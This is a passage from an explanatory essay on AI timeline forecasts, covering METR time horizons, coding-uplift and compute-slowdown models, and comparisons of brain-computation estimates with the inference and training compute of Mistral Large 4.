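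Thomas Kwa of METR thinks the forecast depends far too much on the parameter for how quickly the doublings get easier. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), he notes that changing this parameter can move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. He doubts that time horizon is defined well enough to determine the parameter's value.

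Kwa's alternative model has eight parameters and does not use time horizons. In it, the share of AI research that AI systems can automate rises with effective compute along an S-shaped curve. He assumes this share was between a quarter and a half in January 2026, and that raising it from 50% to 73% takes 4.5 to 67 times as much effective compute. On the same curve, going from 50% to 99% takes 1,000 to 240 million times as much. At his starting growth rates of 2.6-fold a year for compute and fivefold a year for algorithms, that increase would take about three to seven and a half years, before any speed-up from automation. His median date for 99% automation is 2032.

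Kwa's threshold has a clearer meaning than a one-year horizon, but he admits that his inputs are "basically educated guesses". He also couldn't test the model on earlier years, because AI systems did too little AI research before 2025.

The AI Futures Project conceded much of this objection in its next update, in the summer of 2026. The group wrote that it didn't know which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. It added two other ways to set the compute requirement, of which it preferred coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies.

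In the simple version of this method, uplift minus one doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo put the present uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table repeats the calculation with other estimates of present uplift mentioned in the update.

| Source of the estimate | Present uplift | Months until uplift reaches 20 |
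|---|---|---|
| METR study, low end | 1.04 | 44 |
| METR study, high end | 1.2 | 33 |
| Ryan Greenblatt, for all AI research work | 1.7 | 24 |
| Kokotajlo | 2 | 21 |
| Survey of Anthropic's staff, April 2026 | 4 | 13 |

METR thought its result was too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo suspected that Anthropic's staff overestimated how much AI helped them. The range of two and a half years therefore comes from uncertainty about how much AI already helps programmers at AI companies.

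The third method extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company to a guessed threshold. All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent forecasts would be, because the same people guessed the thresholds for all three and every method uses the same model of how effective compute will grow. The update also says that its authors may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing, and that Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before he chose his inputs for it.

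These forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as technically possible. If a government or company chose to slow development, human-level AI would arrive later than forecast even if every number in the forecast were right.

### If compute grows more slowly

Extending the horizon trend by date assumes that whatever has driven it will continue. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, asked what happens if compute drives the trend and compute growth slows.

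Their model has two parts. The horizon depends on effective compute, and better algorithms come from experiments, which also require compute. If a company divides its compute between training and experiments in constant proportions, then in the long run

growth rate of horizon = g × (1 + r) × growth rate of compute.

Here g is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%, and r is the growth in algorithmic efficiency for each unit of growth in experimental compute. Both the horizon and OpenAI's compute had grown at roughly constant rates, so Whitfill and colleagues concluded that g was constant too. Halving the growth rate of compute would then halve the growth rate of the horizon, so a seven-month doubling time would become 14 months.

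Whitfill and colleagues checked this on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in training compute but use the same algorithms. The horizon rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, with g at about 0.45, so ten times the training compute gives a horizon nearly three times as long. The check is fairly weak because it covers only two families and many of the horizons were inferred from scores on other tests. The largest models also seemed to gain a little less than the rest.

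Next, they used OpenAI's spending projections, in which the growth of compute slows from about 2028. A one-month horizon at 50% reliability then arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 if the trend continues. At 80% reliability, it arrives seven years later than the trend implies. The delay is longer because the 80% horizon must grow more to reach one month, so more of its growth happens after compute growth slows. If returns to compute also diminish, as there were some signs of in the largest models, even a one-week horizon arrives seven years later than the trend implies, instead of two.

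If METR's latest results are right, models have already reached a time horizon of one work week (40 hours). A seven-month doubling time from GPT-5's horizon in August 2025 would have put that in early 2028. This is a problem for strict proportionality, because the horizon now doubles almost twice as fast as it did on average from 2019 to 2025, while training compute for the largest models has kept growing about fivefold a year. Either the companies' total research compute has grown faster than that, or something else is now contributing to the horizon's growth. The results don't test the effect of a slowdown, because the slowdown hasn't happened.

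AI systems that do AI research might accelerate progress through software alone. Whitfill and colleagues ruled this out by assuming that compute, not labour, limits the search for better algorithms. When they added human staff to the model, halving the growth of compute still cut the growth of the horizon by about 45%. But human staff numbers grow far more slowly than the amount of work AI systems could do.

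METR investigated this at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the study (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the increase to AI systems' own research. The commentary adds that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. Outsiders would need that analysis to judge whether a shortage of compute will hold back automated researchers.

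Kwa also assumes that compute will grow more slowly from about 2030, yet he expects superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. In his model, automation lets human researchers concentrate on the tasks that AI can't yet do, so research speeds up even as compute growth slows.

Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025) put the chance of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 at about 15%, down from 25% at the beginning of 2025. It expressed little confidence in extending the horizon trend by four years, partly because it forecast slower compute growth towards the end of that period.

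### From passing a test to doing the work

Even a perfect forecast of the time horizon would only predict performance on METR's tasks. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do a day of anybody's job. Its tasks are self-contained, and a program can score the results. The people who set the human times were also new to each task, so their times are closer to those of a new employee or freelancer than to those of someone who knows the project. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

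The horizon also depends on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts a 50% horizon of years to decades by the end of 2026 for software engineering (SWE) tasks that need few new ideas and are easy to check. For the same tasks, it expects a 90% horizon closer to hours or days. A forecaster could therefore get very different dates by choosing different tasks and reliability levels.

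*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Ramez Naam, 2026) compares the horizon forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. From June to October 2026, the length of real research tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% success grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's trend implied. This record covers only four months at one company, but these are the tasks that matter for automating AI research, so the gap is a serious problem for forecasts that treat the horizon as a measure of real work.

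METR has tried to narrow the gap by adding tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, may explain part of the difference. It works well for code and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to use for choosing a research direction, because results may take months to appear and people may disagree about whether they were good.

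The AI Futures Project models this kind of judgement, which it calls research taste, separately from coding. In the summer update, Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, cited unpublished results in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste. Those tests also used tasks with checkable answers, so they don't contradict METR's finding that models still design poor evaluations.

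## How much computation current AI systems use

Forecasts based on test results do not use the brain figure, but the AI systems tested also provide a way to check it. If a system running at one teraflop could do everything a person can, one teraflop would be enough, no matter how many operations the brain performs. No existing system can do that much, but language models now do a fair amount of skilled work, and we can calculate roughly how much computation a model uses from its size.

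### Ten tokens per second

Most of a language model's parameters are multipliers. For each token, the computer multiplies every parameter it uses by an input value and adds the product to a running total. That makes two FLOP per parameter, so

FLOP/s ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens per second.

The active parameters are those the model uses for a given token. GPT-3 uses all of its 175 billion, so each token takes 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP. Many newer models are "mixtures of experts", which contain many smaller networks and use a few of them for each token. In 2019, Eric Drexler noted that this design can make a model's capacity 100 to 1,000 times larger with little extra computation. He compared it to the brain, where different tasks activate different tissue.

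Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, is a convenient example because its size is public. Mistral (2026) lists 52 billion active parameters out of 1.05 trillion. Gerke's *Large 4* gives 49 billion active parameters for the preview version released in early October. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, the model chooses four of its 128 experts at each step and also uses one more that all tokens share.

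The model uses two FLOP for each of its 52 billion active parameters, or about 10^11 FLOP per token. Running it at ten tokens per second therefore takes 1.04 × 10^12 FLOP/s, or about one teraflop. The preview, with 49 billion active parameters, would need 0.98 teraflops. If every parameter were active, the model would need 21 teraflops.

Ten tokens per second is faster than most people read. Cotra equated one second of human reading with three or four words, or roughly five tokens. At that pace, the model needs half a teraflop. The 1.6-teraflop machine that Nagle proposed in 1990 could have done the arithmetic for 15 tokens per second.

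### What the example leaves out

However, the 32 gigabytes of memory in Nagle's machine would have been far too little to run the model. Only one parameter in twenty is active for any token, but the next token may need different experts, so the computer has to keep all of them in memory. Lautier reports in *Mistral Large 4* that the model takes up about 610 gigabytes even when compressed to four bits per parameter, and that Mistral specifies four of Nvidia's B200 or B300 data-centre chips to run it. Other people have compressed it to as little as 233 gigabytes, but no one has published a measurement of how much worse this makes the model.

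The compressed model needs 610 gigabytes of memory for one teraflop of computation, or about 0.6 bytes for each operation per second, which is close to Moravec's old rule of one byte. An RTX 4090 graphics card has only 24 gigabytes, so it would take 26 cards to hold the model. Memory speed is less of a problem. The active parameters take up about 30 gigabytes when compressed, and reading them ten times per second requires 300 gigabytes per second, less than a third of what one card can deliver.

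Four B200 chips can together perform roughly 10^16 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, ten thousand times what a single conversation uses at ten tokens per second. Operators therefore run many conversations at once, so that each reading of the parameters serves many users, which helps explain the low price. Mistral charges $2.10 per million output tokens, so an hour of output at ten tokens per second costs less than eight cents.

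The two-FLOP rule also omits the extra computation that long contexts require. Besides applying its parameters, a language model compares each new token with the tokens before it. In a network with GPT-3's dimensions (96 layers, each 12,288 numbers wide), this adds about 4.7 million FLOP for every earlier token. At GPT-3's limit of 2,048 tokens, the comparisons add only 3%. At a million tokens, which Mistral Large 4 accepts, they would take 13 times as much computation as applying the parameters. Newer designs reduce this, so Mistral's model probably needs less than GPT-3's dimensions would imply. But even without the comparisons, it needs about 10^17 FLOP to read a million tokens, which would take 29 hours at one teraflop.

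A model may also write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers. Mistral Large 4 has low, medium and high settings for this. If a hard question took 20,000 tokens, a one-teraflop machine would need about 35 minutes to answer it. A person might take as long, or might see the answer at once, so ten tokens per second isn't necessarily human speed. Lautier reports that Mistral Large 4 used 47% fewer tokens per task on average, apparently compared with GLM-5.3, a Chinese model with similar programming scores. That saving reduces the computation per task about as much as halving the number of active parameters would.

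### The cost of training

Training a model takes far more computation than running it. Mistral says it used 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, each of which can perform about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At 40% of that speed, together they would perform 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP per day. A three-month run would take 3 × 10^25 FLOP, but this is a guess because both the efficiency and the length of the run are assumed. A one-teraflop machine would need almost a million years to do the same work.

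European law presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Mistral's chips could do that much computation in about a month. News.at reports that Mistral's documents don't show whether its model falls into this category.

The largest training runs are probably much bigger. If they have kept growing fivefold per year from about 10^25 FLOP in early 2023, the largest run of late 2026 used about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. This is an extrapolation, not an estimate for any particular model.

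People need much less training than AI systems do, relative to the work they do afterwards. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (artificial general intelligence, another term for human-level AI), calculates that a brain uses about 20 times as much computation to grow into a competent 20-year-old engineer as it uses in one year of engineering. He contrasts this with Karnofsky's estimate that the ratio for AI might be several hundred million. For Mistral Large 4, the ratio is about a million, based on the rough training figure above and a year of output at ten tokens per second.

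Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, had no good explanation for the difference, but he mentioned Carl Shulman's argument that a network as large as the brain would ideally learn for millions of years, longer than any animal lives. If so, the brain is a very large network trained on little data, while a language model is a smaller one trained on far more text than anyone could read. Byrnes thought there was some truth in this but doubted that it explained most of the difference, partly because people's skills tend to level off long before they die.

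The one-teraflop claim is much less useful for forecasting because training takes so much computation. A machine that could run Mistral Large 4 in real time could not have trained it. Open Philanthropy's 2020 summary of Carlsmith's report similarly warned that, although a $10,000 graphics processor already performed up to 10^14 FLOP/s, creating or training a system as capable as the brain was a substantial further challenge.

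### What the models can do

Mistral Large 4 does some kinds of office and computer work, but not reliably. It completed 59.9% of the tasks in AutomationBench, a test of multi-step procedures that the model carries out largely on its own, while Mistral's previous model completed 6.3%. It scored 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where a model types commands into a computer to complete tasks. In a cybersecurity contest, it solved 18 of 19 problems within 40 minutes. Gerke, who reports the AutomationBench and cybersecurity results, notes that both come from Mistral and that independent tests have not yet confirmed the AutomationBench gain.

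Even if all the scores are right, the model fails two fifths of the tasks in one test and three fifths in another, so it can't simply replace a person doing such work. Lautier places it only fifth among models with public parameters on a general ability index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

The Terminal-Bench result also shows how little a model's ability depends on the amount of computation used to run it. The preview scored 28%, and three more weeks of reinforcement learning in October raised the score to 41%. The active parameters went from a reported 49 billion to 52 billion, so each token took about 6% more computation, while the score increased by almost half.

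More capable models exist, but nobody outside the companies that make them knows how much computation they use. Gerke writes that models from OpenAI and Anthropic are well ahead in software development. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can reportedly finish software tasks that take a person about a working week. But neither company publishes the number of active parameters in its models, which the formula requires. If Astra has ten times as many active parameters as Mistral Large 4, it needs ten teraflops to produce ten tokens per second. So the best evidence that AI can do long and difficult work can't confirm or refute the one-teraflop figure.

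Results on unfamiliar problems are more mixed, as METR found when it had models design evaluations. Byrnes thought in 2023 that people were ahead of AI mainly in "not knowing how to do a task, and then figuring it out," rather than in stored knowledge. Models have improved greatly since then, and many programming tasks involve figuring something out, but the results of those tasks are also easy to check.

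None of the tests reported for Mistral Large 4 involves moving anything. The model reads text and images and writes text, so a robot would need other programs to turn its instructions into movements. Moravec, who wanted machines that could see and move, would have thought these tests covered only part of what a brain does.

### Drexler's and Byrnes's estimates

Drexler argued in 2019 that modest hardware could be enough for the whole brain's work. He avoided counting neurons or synapses and instead compared what a machine needs for a narrow task with the share of the brain that a person might use for it:

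brain figure = machine's FLOP/s ÷ share of the brain's activity.

The table shows his three main comparisons. The last column follows from his numbers.

| Task | Machine's FLOP/s | Assumed share of the brain's activity | Brain figure, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying ten images per second | 10^10 | 0.1% | 10^13 |
| Transcribing speech | 10^9 | 0.1% | 10^12 |
| Translating one sentence per second | 10^11 | 1% | 10^13 |

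The speech comparison gives exactly one teraflop. Drexler concluded more cautiously that a machine with 10^15 FLOP/s, which cost about $150,000 in 2017, probably equals or exceeds the brain in raw computing capacity. Someone who rejects this conclusion on the evidence of image classification would have to believe that the task needs less than a hundred-thousandth of the brain's activity.

The shares are Drexler's guesses, and he invited readers to try their own. For the early stages of vision, he thought it would be difficult to defend a share above 10% or below 0.1%. He used 0.1%, which gives the highest brain figure in that range, while 10% would give only a tenth of a teraflop. But his choice of tasks probably makes the results too low. He could include only tasks that machines already did well, which are likely to be the ones that need the least computation. A program that transcribes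 speech also doesn't have to understand it.

Chess is an extreme example of the same problem. Byrnes quotes Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, who said in 2018 that superhuman chess needs a brain "very much smaller than an insect brain". Byrnes thinks this is plausible, because a network with fewer than 50 million parameters can probably play at that level, and a honey bee has about a billion synapses. Before computers played chess well, it had seemed to require all of a person's intelligence. Science might also need much less than a human brain, as Christiano thought possible, but computers' success at chess is no evidence that it does.

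Byrnes estimated the hardware needed for a more demanding goal, an AI that could do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. He thought there was a 75% chance that, about three years after people learned how to build such an AI, a gaming PC with a single RTX 4090 could run it at human speed. At the time, the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was that an AI matching humans would need 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, several thousand times the card's speed. Yudkowsky went lower than Byrnes and said he wouldn't be surprised if a home computer from 1995 could eventually do it.

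Byrnes started with Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^15 spike arrivals per second. He lowered the upper end to 10^14 because he thought the brain has closer to 10^14 synapses than 10^15 and that the average firing rate is closer to 0.1 per second than one. Allowing one FLOP per arrival gives at most 10^14 FLOP/s, and the card performs 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s.

He regarded this as a very conservative upper limit, because a programmer who understood the brain's methods could implement them directly instead of simulating neurons. He compared this to emulating the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 megahertz. In 2011 a faithful emulator needed a 3-gigahertz PC, but in the 1990s people had played the same games on 25-megahertz PCs with cruder emulators. For the brain, he suggested a saving of perhaps a hundredfold, a number he admitted was "without justification". Dividing his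 range by a hundred gives 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP/s, or 0.1 to 1 teraflop.

### Whether the brain would fit on a gaming PC

Byrnes also had to argue that the card has enough memory. He guessed that a tenth of the cortex mainly stores the sort of knowledge found in language models. GPT-3 would compress to about 100 gigabytes, and he thought it contained a hundred times as many facts as any person knows. By this reasoning, one person's knowledge of this sort would take up about one gigabyte, and the whole cortex would hold about ten gigabytes, or a thousandth of a bit per synapse.

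In 2024, Byrnes raised the limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. He thought the correction changed little, but 100 gigabytes is four times the card's memory, so at the new limit the PC would have to store most of the knowledge in slower memory. This might still work if, as Byrnes suspects, people use only a small part of what they know at any moment.

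In the comments on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, one reader objected that a graphics card reaches its rated speed only when it multiplies large, dense tables of numbers. The brain's connections are sparse, so most entries in such a table would be zero, and he estimated that this kind of hardware would need 10^17 FLOP/s to run a model of the brain. Reading the synapses would be another bottleneck. At one byte per operation, the model would have to read 10^14 bytes per second, which would take a hundred RTX 4090s. Another commenter, an engineer who works on AI chips, estimated that the synapses would take up 68 terabytes and that a machine with enough memory would need 960 data-centre chips and cost about $50 million.

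Byrnes replied that the engineer's calculation assumes a program has to match the brain neuron for neuron. He expected a programmer to treat a column of 100 neurons as a single unit and implement it in whatever way suits the chip. Moravec had earlier given the same reply to people who counted synapses. The weakness of both replies is that nobody knows how to write that program.

Byrnes gave the first reader a different answer. He denied that the brain does more thinking per operation than a language model, citing his own comparison of GPT-3 with the brain's language areas. He estimated that one forward and backward pass through GPT-3 takes 3 × 10^11 FLOP and that a 0.3-second thought in a tenth of the cortex takes 3 × 10^12, so GPT-3 seemed ten times as efficient. But his figure for GPT-3 is too low. A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward one, so together they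 take six FLOP per parameter, or 10^12 FLOP. This reduces GPT-3's advantage to threefold, and even that depends on equating one token with one thought.

### The rest of a brain's work

Mistral Large 4 doesn't learn while it runs, because its parameters stay the same. It can use anything in its current context, but that information isn't available in later conversations unless someone stores it and supplies it again. Byrnes considers continuous learning "absolutely critical for real AGI" and believes the kind of AI he describes needs important new ideas. His estimate is therefore for an algorithm nobody has yet, so the success of language models doesn't directly confirm it.

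The extra computation for learning might be modest. At six FLOP per active parameter instead of two, updating the model after every token would raise the computation required from one teraflop to three at ten tokens per second. It is harder to make the model learn something useful from a few examples without damaging what it has already learned, and faster hardware doesn't provide a method for that.

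The amount of computation needed for perception is much less certain. Mistral Large 4 processes images with a vision encoder that has 1.6 billion parameters, but a robot needs to interpret a continuous stream of images. Estimates of the computation needed to match the retina alone range from Moravec's 0.001 teraflops to the 100 teraflops implied by one of the network models.

Byrnes thinks controlling a body requires few computing resources. He argues that existing programs for robot movement, speech and image analysis already work "at least decently" and would each fit into less than a gigabyte. He also believes the cerebellum mostly compensates for the slowness of nerve signals, so a computer would hardly need an equivalent. But cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen demands more of a machine than working decently in a laboratory.

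Drexler's method gives a rough estimate of about ten teraflops for the whole brain, if Mistral Large 4 running at ten tokens per second does the work of a tenth of it. The tenth is Byrnes's guess for the share of the cortex that stores the kind of knowledge found in language models. One commenter objected that using this guess assumes the conclusion, because nobody has shown that a language model has all the capacity that human language requires.

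Brain recordings provide some evidence that language models and the brain do similar work. Another commenter cited studies in which language models predicted activity in people's language areas, and one in which the order of a model's layers matched the order of activity in the brain. Byrnes replied that such a match can mislead. If the visual cortex were one kind of neural network, researchers who knew only a different kind might find similar features in similar layers and wrongly conclude that the visual cortex was the kind they knew. If the model does only a hundredth of the brain's work, the same calculation gives 100 teraflops, Moravec's figure from 1998.
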